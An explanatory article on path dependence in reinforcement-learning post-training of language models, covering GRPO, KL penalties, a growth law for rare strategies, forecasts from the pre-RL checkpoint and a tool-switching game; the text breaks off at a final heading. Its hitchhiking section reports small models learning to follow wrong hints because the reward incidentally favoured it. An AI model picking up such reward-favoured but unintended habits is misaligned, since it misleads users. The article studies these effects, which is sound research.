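# Path dependence in RL post-training: how starting behaviour and seed demonstrations shape what a language model learns

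## What is RL post-training, and what does it mean for it to be path dependent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage of training a language model. The model produces answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to improve a model's mathematics, programming and tool use, and to shape how it behaves towards users. RL post-training is path dependent if the finished model's behaviour depends on the route training took as well as on the problems and the scoring rule. Two laboratories could use the same problems and scoring rule and still end up with models that behave differently, for example because their starting models behaved differently, or because a few lucky answers early in one run made a different method more likely.

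### From text prediction to reward

Most of a model's training happens before any reward is used. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and then on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days.

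Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" A model fresh from pretraining may continue with the answer, 408, or with four more exercises, since worksheets look like that. Developers narrow the range of responses with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses token by token. Here the examples would be worked solutions that end in a clearly marked answer. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses and moves the model towards the better one. RL usually comes last. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RL with verifiable rewards as teaching judgement against a program such as a unit test.

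The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a newer model, but developers do not have to follow it. One variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL so that researchers can study what the pretraining data contribute. But that variant's base model had already learned from instructions and worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in its training text.

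Sometimes SFT serves mainly to prepare the model for RL. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which concerns a model for operations research, reports 25 imitation updates on 1,410 checked demonstrations, intended to make useful attempts more likely once RL began. Of these, 405 covered problems on which the base model had scored zero. Demonstrations that put a behaviour into the model before RL are called *seed demonstrations*. They are unrelated to the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance events of a run, such as which answers the model samples and the order in which problems arrive.

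### Eight attempts at one problem

RL treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?" Each complete response is a *rollout*, and the eight form a *group*. Three reach 408. Two of these split 24 into 20 and 4 and add 340 to 68, and the third multiplies 17 by 25 and subtracts 17. The other five make a mistake and get a different answer. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the final number is 408 and 0 otherwise.

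The algorithm known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into *advantages* by comparing each rollout with its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With three successes in eight, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three successful rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the other five. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving a token's probability far from its value when the model wrote the rollouts. The model then samples new rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and about 144,000 questions.

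The reward depends only on the final number, so the split and the shortcut earn the same reward, as would a muddled derivation that reached 408. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, however many of the rollouts were wrong.

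*Pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, measures whether there are any successes to find. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 3/8, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 98% of the time. At p = 1/100, it does so about 8% of the time, so more than nine groups in ten contain no success to reinforce.

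Many recipes add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the model as it was before RL. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets the price of moving; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. It follows, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, stress, that responses with equal rewards keep their starting proportions at every value of β. If the model begins by splitting 24 nine times as often as it takes the shortcut through 25, and both methods always reach 408, the optimum leaves them at nine to one. Most current recipes set β to zero,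 however. The objective then contains nothing that decides between the two methods, and the dynamics of training settle the matter.

### The definition

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training and the dynamics of learning. They wrote about neural networks in general and were interested in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. If traits persist, developers can learn something about the finished model from a safety check halfway through training.

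They described two extremes. With maximum path dependence, early learning differs from run to run, whatever the network learns early persists and shapes later learning, and a small intervention near the start can have large effects. With minimum path dependence, late training removes the early mechanisms and all runs arrive at much the same model. They also listed eight separate properties, including variance across random seeds, sensitivity to early interventions and the survival of early circuits. They grouped these properties together on the hypothesis, which they said was unproved, that all eight rise and fall together. Robert Kirk objected in the comments that some training processes are probably path dependent and others not, so path dependence is a property of a particular process and not of machine learning as a whole, and Hubinger agreed.

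In another exchange under the post, two commenters agreed about how a network behaved but used "path dependence" to mean two different properties. The first was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training runs replicate so well. The second replied with the example of a small network trained on toy data. Without a regulariser (a term that penalises large weights), the network settles on one decision boundary. With a regulariser for roughly the first 100 steps and none afterwards, it settles on a different boundary, which then persists for at least 5,000 steps. Random restarts would almost never find that second boundary, but this brief regularisation does. The first commenter accepted all of this and still declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs that ordinary training produces.

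### Three claims and how to test them

Saying that RL post-training is path dependent can mean that the outcome depends on the starting distribution, that it depends on chance, or that behaviour learned early in training becomes hard to change later. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An experimenter can test for dependence on the starting distribution by changing only the model that enters RL and keeping the problems, reward and algorithm the same. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They fine-tuned one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the correct answer, trained a second away from it and left a third unchanged, then ran the same RL on all three.

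| Starting model | Solved before RL | After RL, right-or-wrong reward | After RL, partial credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, the result depended almost entirely on the starting model. Partial credit for intermediate steps closed the gap between the primed copy and the unmodified one, but not for the copy that Clay and colleagues had trained away from the answer. Whether the start matters therefore depends on both the starting model and the reward, and a developer who finds path dependence under one reward cannot assume it under another. Each figure comes from one problem and 128 samples, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but gives little evidence of its usual size.

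Testing whether a result depends on chance requires keeping the starting model and recipe fixed while varying the random seed. Kirk remarked in 2022 that different seeds give quite different results in almost any RL paper, but this was about RL in general, much of which trained agents from scratch in games and simulators. A pretrained language model starts with strong habits, which may outweigh the effect of the seed. Li and colleagues found cases of this when they trained small transformers without a KL penalty on artificial tasks in which several answers earned the same reward. In one family of tasks, the model gave up its varied preferences and settled on a single answer within each set of equally good ones, whatever the random seed. In two other tasks, the outcome ranged from sharper preferences to a partial collapse, and the pretrained model determined which. Runs with different seeds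 can therefore agree even when the result depends on the starting model.

Lock-in, the strongest of the three claims, means that a strategy adopted early persists even though a better one exists or the reward has changed. A run cannot show lock-in if the reward stays the same and the early strategy remains as good as any other, because training then does not favour switching. The direct test is to change the reward midway and see whether the run recovers, preferably comparing it with a fresh copy of the starting model trained on the new reward for the same number of updates. If the original run catches up with the fresh copy, the early strategy only delayed learning.

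Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used a similar design. Identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which they answered A or B twice, with eight plays per update for 64 updates. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, while the other received the same sequence of rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then trained both copies on a new version of the game, with a separate run for each of the four possible answer sequences, including one that reversed the earlier rule. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by about four percentage points more than their twins on average, and they did so in all eight pairs. This is path dependence without lock-in, because on average the earlier training made later learning faster, though the result comes from a very small model and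 a game with only four possible answers. Schulz also found that a conventional evaluation before the second task does not necessarily reveal the difference, which makes path dependence harder to measure.

### Why RL is a likelier home for path dependence than imitation

In SFT the dataset is fixed, so the model's mistakes on the first thousand examples have no effect on the next thousand. In RL the model's current behaviour determines its next training data. *DeepSeekMath* compares methods by where their training responses come from, with SFT using a fixed dataset and GRPO sampling from the current policy. This distinction is separate from the one between imitation and reward. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, for example, trains the model on its own correct answers but samples them all from a frozen copy, so later updates don't change the data. Its online version samples from the model as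 it changes, so each update affects the data used for later ones.

A commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this loop to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems, because it arises by default in RL and not in ordinary next-token training. Rege (2026) formalises the idea in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. A training event in RL updates the learner, and the updated learner then affects which data come next. One can therefore measure how much an early rollout mattered in two ways, by removing its update and then either replaying the rest of the recorded data or letting the altered learner collect new data. Both methods use the same data when later data do not depend on the learner, but otherwise their results can differ, even in sign, as they do in a two-option case that Rege constructs.

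The multiplication problem shows the loop on a small scale. Suppose the split and the shortcut are the only methods, both are always correct, and each starts with a probability of one half. Under the update rule in Rege's worked example, with a step size of 0.5, a first attempt that uses the split raises the split's probability to 73%. If the first attempt uses the shortcut instead, the split's probability falls to 27%. The reward favours neither method, and the rule takes larger steps for rarer choices, so the log-odds don't drift on average. But two identical runs that differ only in their first attempt will draw their second from very different distributions.

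Imitation can also be path dependent. The toy network with the persistent boundary learned from a fixed dataset, with no loop. And while the loop can drive runs apart, it can also correct a policy's errors. Schulz recounts an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent trained on exactly the data that an active agent had generated, with the same architecture and loss, but failed to learn the task that the active agent learned. A plausible reason is that training on its own behaviour exposes an agent's errors. A policy that overweights a bad method will sample it often, collect low rewards and shift away from it, provided that it still samples something better.

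## Why does RL strengthen what a model already does?

A policy can shift towards a better method only if it already samples that method. Ordinary policy-gradient training strengthens common behaviours much faster than rare ones, so for a long time it can favour a common, fairly good behaviour over a rare, better one.

### The growth law for two strategies

Suppose the model knows only two methods for the earlier multiplication problem. The shortcut through 25 gets the right answer 90% of the time, and the split into 20 and 4 gets it 60% of the time. Let p be the *prevalence* of the shortcut, the share of rollouts that use it. The split's share is then 1 − p. The reward difference between the methods, d, is 0.3.

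In the simplest model of a policy, each method has one adjustable number, its *logit*, and a softmax turns logits into probabilities: each method's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. RL then moves the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give that direction for each logit:

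push on a method's logit = its share × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward lies (1 − p)d below the shortcut's reward and pd above the split's. The gradient therefore pushes the shortcut's logit up by p(1 − p)d and the split's logit down by the same amount. The gap between the two logits is the log-odds of the shortcut, log(p/(1 − p)), which rises at the rate

2p(1 − p)d

A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the prevalence itself rises at the rate

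dp/dt = 2d · p²(1 − p)²

How often a policy already uses a shortcut affects how quickly RL strengthens it in two ways. A policy that rarely tries the shortcut gets little evidence that it works. The same evidence also raises the shortcut's share of attempts by less when that share is small. For example, raising the log-odds by 0.1 takes a method from 50% to 52.5%, but from 1% to only 1.1%.

Integrating this equation gives the time that the shortcut needs to grow from a starting prevalence p₀ to one half. In units of 1/(2d), it is

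1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

| Starting prevalence | Time to reach 50% | Prevalence after 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 97% |
| 1% | 108 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 0.1% |

For rare methods the first term dominates, so a method that starts ten times rarer takes almost ten times as long. Most of that time passes early on. A method that starts at 1% needs 108 units in total, and it takes 51 of them to reach 2%.

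A small seed can therefore make a large difference, because developers usually stop a run after a set number of updates. If they stop at 50 units, a model that began with the shortcut in 10% of its rollouts will use it almost every time, while a model that began at 1% will have reached only 2%. The gap between them will have grown from nine percentage points to about 95. By 150 units, the two models would stand at about 99% and 97%. But anyone who looked only at the second model at 50 units might conclude that the reward doesn't favour the shortcut, or that the model can't learn it. The outcome at 50 units depends on the starting distribution only because training stopped before the second model could catch up.

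The law describes the average update of some algorithms in current use. One is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) proves that its expected update in this simplified model is the plain gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in a group. With 16 rollouts, training follows the same path at 15/16 of the speed.

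A rare method's disadvantage depends partly on the update rule, and some rules make it smaller. Much of the literature uses the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, in which the log-odds rise at the constant rate d however rare the method is. In the same units, the times to reach one half from 10%, 1% and 0.1% are 4.4, 9.2 and 13.8. A start at 1% therefore takes about twice as long as a start at 10%, compared with eight times as long under the plain gradient. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) explains that the replicator equation corresponds to natural-gradient or mirror-descent updates, which measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits. The paper uses the equation because it is easy to solve, and notes that ordinary gradient ascent on logits doesn't follow it.

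A trained language model shows the same tendency. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) examined the rollouts that a model produced during GRPO training on 800 problems. It ranked the correct rollouts for each problem by probability and checked whether training had made each one more likely. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct rollouts that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. The ranking used the probability of the whole text, so a common method in unusual wording would also count as rare. The result is consistent with the growth law but does not measure its exponent.

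### How a good strategy can hold back a better one

With two strategies the better one always gains, however slowly. With three it can lose ground. Suppose the model starts as follows:

| Strategy | Share | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1.0 | +0.005 |
| Good | 49% | 0.8 | +0.146 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.2 | −0.151 |

The average reward is 0.502. The best strategy beats it by 0.498 and the good one by only 0.298, but the good strategy is 49 times as common. The push on a strategy is its share multiplied by its margin over the average, so the good strategy gets the larger push. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) states that, for any number of strategies, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes. Here the logarithm of the ratio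 of the best strategy's share to the good one's falls at a rate of 0.141, although the best strategy earns more.

At first the best strategy's share hardly changes, because it gains about as much from the poor strategy's decline as it loses to the good strategy, but then it falls. If each logit changes at the rate of its push, the equations give the good strategy about 90% of rollouts within a dozen units of time. The best strategy's share falls to around 0.1% by about 1,500 units and takes several thousand more to reach 50%. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching the reward curve would see quick progress followed by a long plateau at 0.8.

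The poor strategy causes the delay. As long as it keeps the average reward well below 0.8, the good strategy counts as an improvement, and its large share turns that into a strong push. Mei and colleagues found a condition under which the best strategy is safe. With three strategies, its share is certain to keep growing from the moment that

share of best / share of worst ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

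where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. Before that point the share may rise or fall. In the example the right-hand side is 1.5 and the ratio starts at 0.02, so the guarantee applies only after the poor strategy has become rarer than the best one. The formula also shows what can make the wait long, namely a runner-up that is nearly as good as the best and far better than the rest.

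Mei and colleagues simulated a similar case, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, from two starting points. In both, the worst strategy started with 94% of the probability. When the best strategy started with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within about 100 updates. When those two shares were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best strategy. The simulation used exact gradients, so the difference was not due to chance.

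Policy-gradient training can suppress the best response even when the starting model gives it fairly often. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training raises the expected reward at every step, yet first drives the best response's probability down to an exponentially small value. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. In contrast, sampling from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring response would find the best one after a handful of attempts. The problem is an artificial worst case, so it proves that such a collapse is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

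Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty tying the policy to its starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, even though the starting model does produce the best response. A penalty strong enough to protect the best response also stops the policy from improving enough, while one weak enough to allow that improvement starts to pull the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare. They instead apply a strong penalty and repeatedly reset its reference point to the latest policy, so that small, safe improvements accumulate over many rounds. This procedure approximates mirror descent, in which the log-ratio between two strategies grows in proportion to the difference in their rewards. In the three-strategy example, the best strategy would gain on the good one from the first step.

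### Slow growth and practical extinction

With exact gradients, the slow phase always ends, though the starting point determines how long it lasts. Mei and colleagues proved that, from any starting point, the gap between the policy's reward and the maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, because the best strategy's probability never reaches zero.

Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. A strategy with a probability of 1% seldom appears in a group of eight, and once it falls to 0.1% it is missing from more than 99% of groups. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so in the simplified model the logit of an absent strategy doesn't change. The logits of the successful strategies that appeared go up, so the absent strategy's probability usually falls. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write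 that a strategy whose probability is far below one over the group size receives effectively no gradient, and they call its loss irreversible.

In theory, a model can recover a strategy it has stopped using. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient, estimated from samples over a finite set of actions, converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so with unlimited time the policy will try the lost strategy again and learn from it. But a training run lasts for only hundreds or thousands of updates, and the wait can be far longer than that, so for practical purposes the strategy is lost.

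More aggressive algorithms can lose a strategy permanently. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that natural policy gradient, when it works from samples, has a positive probability of settling on a worse action forever. A long enough run of samples of one action can raise its probability so fast that the policy never samples the others again. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient follows the replicator equation. A developer who switches to such a rule to make rare strategies grow quickly therefore takes on a risk that the slower rule doesn't have.

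d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether a larger budget brings lost strategies back. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO on tasks with several distinct correct solutions, and measured the chance that two correct answers to a problem used different solutions. With 16 rollouts per group and eight passes through the problems, that chance was 0.4% at the end of training. With 50% more rollouts, it was 1.3% if they spent the extra on more passes and 0.8% if they spent it on larger groups. All correct solutions earned the same reward in these tasks, so the gradient had no reason to restore the missing ones. A lost strategy with a higher reward would have a better chance of recovery, and the experiment doesn't show how much better.

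### Forecasting from the checkpoint before RL

The growth law depends on how common a behaviour is and how much better the rollouts containing it score, and a developer can measure both before RL begins. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses these measurements to study which of the behaviours present after SFT would survive RL in Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. It finds that the SFT checkpoint predicts alignment-relevant behaviour, but that the prevalence of a behaviour can change dramatically during RL.

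Its equation for the log-odds L of a behaviour with prevalence π is

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here g is the behaviour's *selective advantage*, or how much rollouts with the behaviour outscore rollouts without it, and κη is a constant that describes how fast the model learns under the training recipe. The factor π(1 − π) makes this equation the softmax law derived above, with g in place of d, though the report calls it a replicator-type equation.

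The two quantities differ in their units because Reflection AI measures g in standard deviations of the reward within a group, following GRPO, which divides by that standard deviation. This division helps rare behaviours. Suppose one strategy always succeeds and the other always fails. When the successful strategy is rare, rewards within a group vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the few successes. Under the plain gradient, the successful strategy takes 13, 108 and 1,013 units of time to reach a probability of one half from 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Under GRPO, these times fall to about 5, 20 and 63 if groups are large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately. A small head start therefore still matters under GRPO, but less than under the plain gradient.

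Reflection AI measured π and g from a few dozen scored groups at step 0 and fitted κη once, on a single completed run. It then tested two kinds of forecast.

If the probability of each rollout grows in proportion to its advantage, the average reward rises at a rate of κησ, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Progress is therefore fast while attempts differ in quality and stops when they all score alike. Across 318 post-training runs, the gains predicted by this equation correlated with the actual gains at r = 0.79. Predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling, the score a model would get if it always produced the best of its k attempts, correlated at r = 0.46. The distribution of a model's attempts was thus a much better guide to its gains than its best performance.

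The second kind of forecast was about misbehaviours that an automatic grader could detect. Using only the same constant and measurements from step 0, the behaviour equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes against template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting. It also seeded some wanted behaviours, such as declining to answer when unsure, which the initial policy rarely did.

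The 318 runs support the behaviour equation only indirectly, because they tested the reward equation, and the two equations give different rates where both apply. When the behaviour is success itself, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, both equations describe the growth of π. The reward equation gives a rate of κη(π(1 − π))^½, while the behaviour equation gives 2κη(π(1 − π))^(3/2), which is about fifty times slower at a prevalence of 1%. The correlation of 0.79 is good evidence that the spread of rewards drives learning, but it doesn't show how much rarity slows a behaviour's growth. Forecasting whether a misbehaviour grows or shrinks doesn't show this either, since the direction depends only on the sign of g.

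### Behaviours that the reward ignores

If g is close to zero, the equation predicts no change. Reflection AI describes such behaviours as frozen at their SFT prevalence. Suppose that after SFT a model uses British spelling in 30% of its mathematical solutions, and that spelling is unrelated to whether the answer is right. After RL on mathematics, the model should still use British spelling in about 30% of them, so this habit comes entirely from what came before RL. A harmful habit that the reward neither favours nor penalises would survive in the same way.

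The freeze applies when a behaviour is compared with everything else the model does, but not when two successful strategies are compared with each other. Suppose two methods always succeed, with shares of 30% and 10%, and the other 60% of rollouts fail. Both methods beat the average reward of 0.4 by 0.6, so both gain on the rest of the model's behaviour. But the push on each method is multiplied by its share, so the more common one gains faster, and the log-ratio between them grows at 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.12. Sinha and colleagues show that equal rewards don't stop the less common of two successful methods from falling behind the other.

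A behaviour can also have a selective advantage without helping to earn the reward. What matters is whether it tends to appear in high-scoring rollouts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that one can read off from the text of a response, the equation is

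change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and w

where w is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the responses that have it become more likely, whatever the cause.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They varied how often the training hints were right, then measured how much wrong hints swayed the finished model. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the finished model. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. A plausible reason is that a model that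 can't yet do the arithmetic earns more reward by following hints than by guessing when the hints are right more than 25% of the time, the success rate of a random guess among four options. Following hints then has a positive g even though nobody set out to reward it.

In every condition, the sum of the covariances matched the measured change in the model's deference to hints to within 0.016. This close fit doesn't show that the equation can predict changes, because the Price equation is an identity and w is known only after the update. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an accounting mechanism. Reflection AI's equation can make predictions, but only by assuming that g stays at its starting value. The split between runs with identical hint accuracy shows a limit of this approach, because a single measurement made before RL can't predict two different outcomes.

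### What the law leaves out

The derivation treats a policy as a short list of strategies with independent logits. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the same simplification and list what it omits: KL and entropy terms, clipping, the effects of finite steps and the optimiser, and parameters shared between strategies.

The law also treats the reward difference d as fixed, but in practice it changes as the model learns. A model may carry out the shortcut badly at first and get better with practice, which raises d as well as p. A behaviour can also lose its advantage when competing behaviours improve. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a second small model during 20 updates on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger and those that correlated negatively became weaker, as the law would suggest, but the initial correlation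 did not predict the eventual size of the change. Most of these changes had levelled off by the third to fifth update, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

The most serious omission is generalisation. A language model's behaviours all depend on the same weights, so an update that strengthens one can strengthen or weaken another that never appeared in the rewarded rollouts. Hitchhiking, by contrast, requires the two behaviours to occur together. A behaviour with g close to zero may therefore become more or less common because training changed a related one. Similarly, a method with zero prevalence on hard problems can become common there after RL has rewarded it on easier ones.

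## How rare can a behaviour be before RL fails to find it?

Groups in which every attempt fails teach the model nothing, and they can make up most of a run. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write programs for AMD graphics processors, gives a typical example. If 6% of attempts succeed and each group contains eight, over 60% of groups produce no gradient. For a much rarer behaviour, a whole run may contain only a few groups with even one success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many such groups a run needs.

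### The key and the hammer

They built a text game in which a player must get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer works and the key never does. A failed key produces the same message in both worlds, so a single failure may be bad luck. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

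Suppose the world has changed in 5% of games. After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it has changed at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better bet once this probability passes 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player who switched tools with exactly the Bayesian probability. They therefore knew how often the training text showed each behaviour, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model. The models copied the player closely, switching 56% of the time after two failures. RL then made them choose the better bet more often. Switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better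 bet, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. RL did not simply make the models favour the key, even though the key had worked in most of the rewarded games.

To make the switch rare, the researchers replaced most of the games with those of a second scripted player, who switched only after four failures, too late to help. Depending on the mixture, a switch after two failures appeared in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the training text. They ran GRPO on ten models at each of seven levels of rarity, with three group sizes, for a total of 210 runs. When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it. In these runs, the models' small initial probability of switching also fell by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

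The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model didn't learn to switch tools for any of the rules. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some of them in only 19. In the successful runs, the model seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. In one of these runs, it never tried the other tool for one of the rules during RL, but its probability of switching for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

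The researchers count a run as having "taken off" if it learns more than half of the rules. Even when the switch was most common, only 21 of 30 runs took off, and at the rarest level where any took off, 10 of 30 did. Runs from the same starting model could take off with one group size and fail with another.

### Counting groups instead of attempts

Group size mattered even when the number of attempts stayed the same. With the most common switch and 102,400 attempts, nine runs in ten took off with groups of 4 or 16, three in ten with groups of 64, and one in ten with groups of 256. Larger groups cover fewer problems, and the researchers found they could predict take-off by counting the groups that contain at least one winning switch. If a single attempt at problem i has probability qᵢ of switching at the right moment and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability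 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N. Summing this over every group in the run gives the *expected number of successful groups*, which depends only on the starting model and the training plan, so a developer can compute it before training.

Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, one problem in twenty needs the switch, and each attempt at such a problem has a 5% chance of switching and succeeding. About 5,120 attempts then fall on problems that need the switch, and about 256 of those succeed, whatever the group size.

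| Group size | Groups in the run | Groups on problems that need the switch | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 237 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 179 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 77 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

With groups of 256 samples, nearly every group on a relevant problem contains at least one success, and the average is about 13 per group. But the run has only 20 groups on relevant problems, so at most 20 groups can contain a success.

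Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to 400 runs, with D as the expected number of successful groups:

probability of take-off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

With about 35 successful groups, training has a 50% chance of taking off. The chance is 10% with 10 successful groups and 90% with 80. If this curve applied to the illustration, training would almost certainly take off with groups of 4, and would do so about a quarter of the time with groups of 256.

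The researchers explain that a second successful attempt in a group adds little, because the first already directs the update towards the hammer. The growth law doesn't account for this, since it implies that larger groups should learn slightly faster. The reason is probably how the successes are spread over the run. Each update used 512 attempts, which covers 128 problems with groups of 4 but only two with groups of 256. In the illustration, about nine in ten updates with groups of 256 would contain no problem that needs the switch, so their rewards would all favour the key.

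### More budget, repeated problems and restarts

The count suggested that the 90 failed runs had been too short. The researchers reran the switch that appeared in 1 in 232 decisions, using ten runs with four times the original budget and ten with eight times. Fifteen of the 20 took off, close to the 15.1 predicted by the curve. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that half of the runs would take off with about 40 times the original budget.

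Repeating problems also helps, because each repeat creates a new group. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. Repetition helped even when the total number of groups stayed the same. In that case, 6 in 10 runs took off when they showed each problem once or 4 times, 8 in 10 when they showed it 8 times, and 10 in 10 when they showed it 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about 6 in 10 throughout, because it is based on the starting model's success rate and doesn't include what the model learns during training. After 100 updates, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it hadn't seen.

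Restarting a run discards its progress. When the researchers split one training budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, at least one start took off in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 seeds, respectively. But when they continued runs that had failed to take off, 21 of 30 then did, a rate they could not distinguish from the 9 in 10 for runs from the original model. A failed run had therefore not locked the model into using the key. The model needed more successes, which a longer run could supply.

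The researchers repeated seven of these tests under twelve changes to the recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but how many successful groups a run needed varied. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number needed, and a strong KL penalty or division by the standard deviation raised it by about half. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

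The figure of 35 is specific to these tiny models and their one synthetic world. The researchers couldn't reliably predict the threshold for recipes outside the range they had fitted. They also tried the game on the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but it won only 60% of the ordinary games, too few for RL to be practical. A developer can use the same counting method, but would have to find the threshold for a large model by experiment.

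### Setting the starting probability directly

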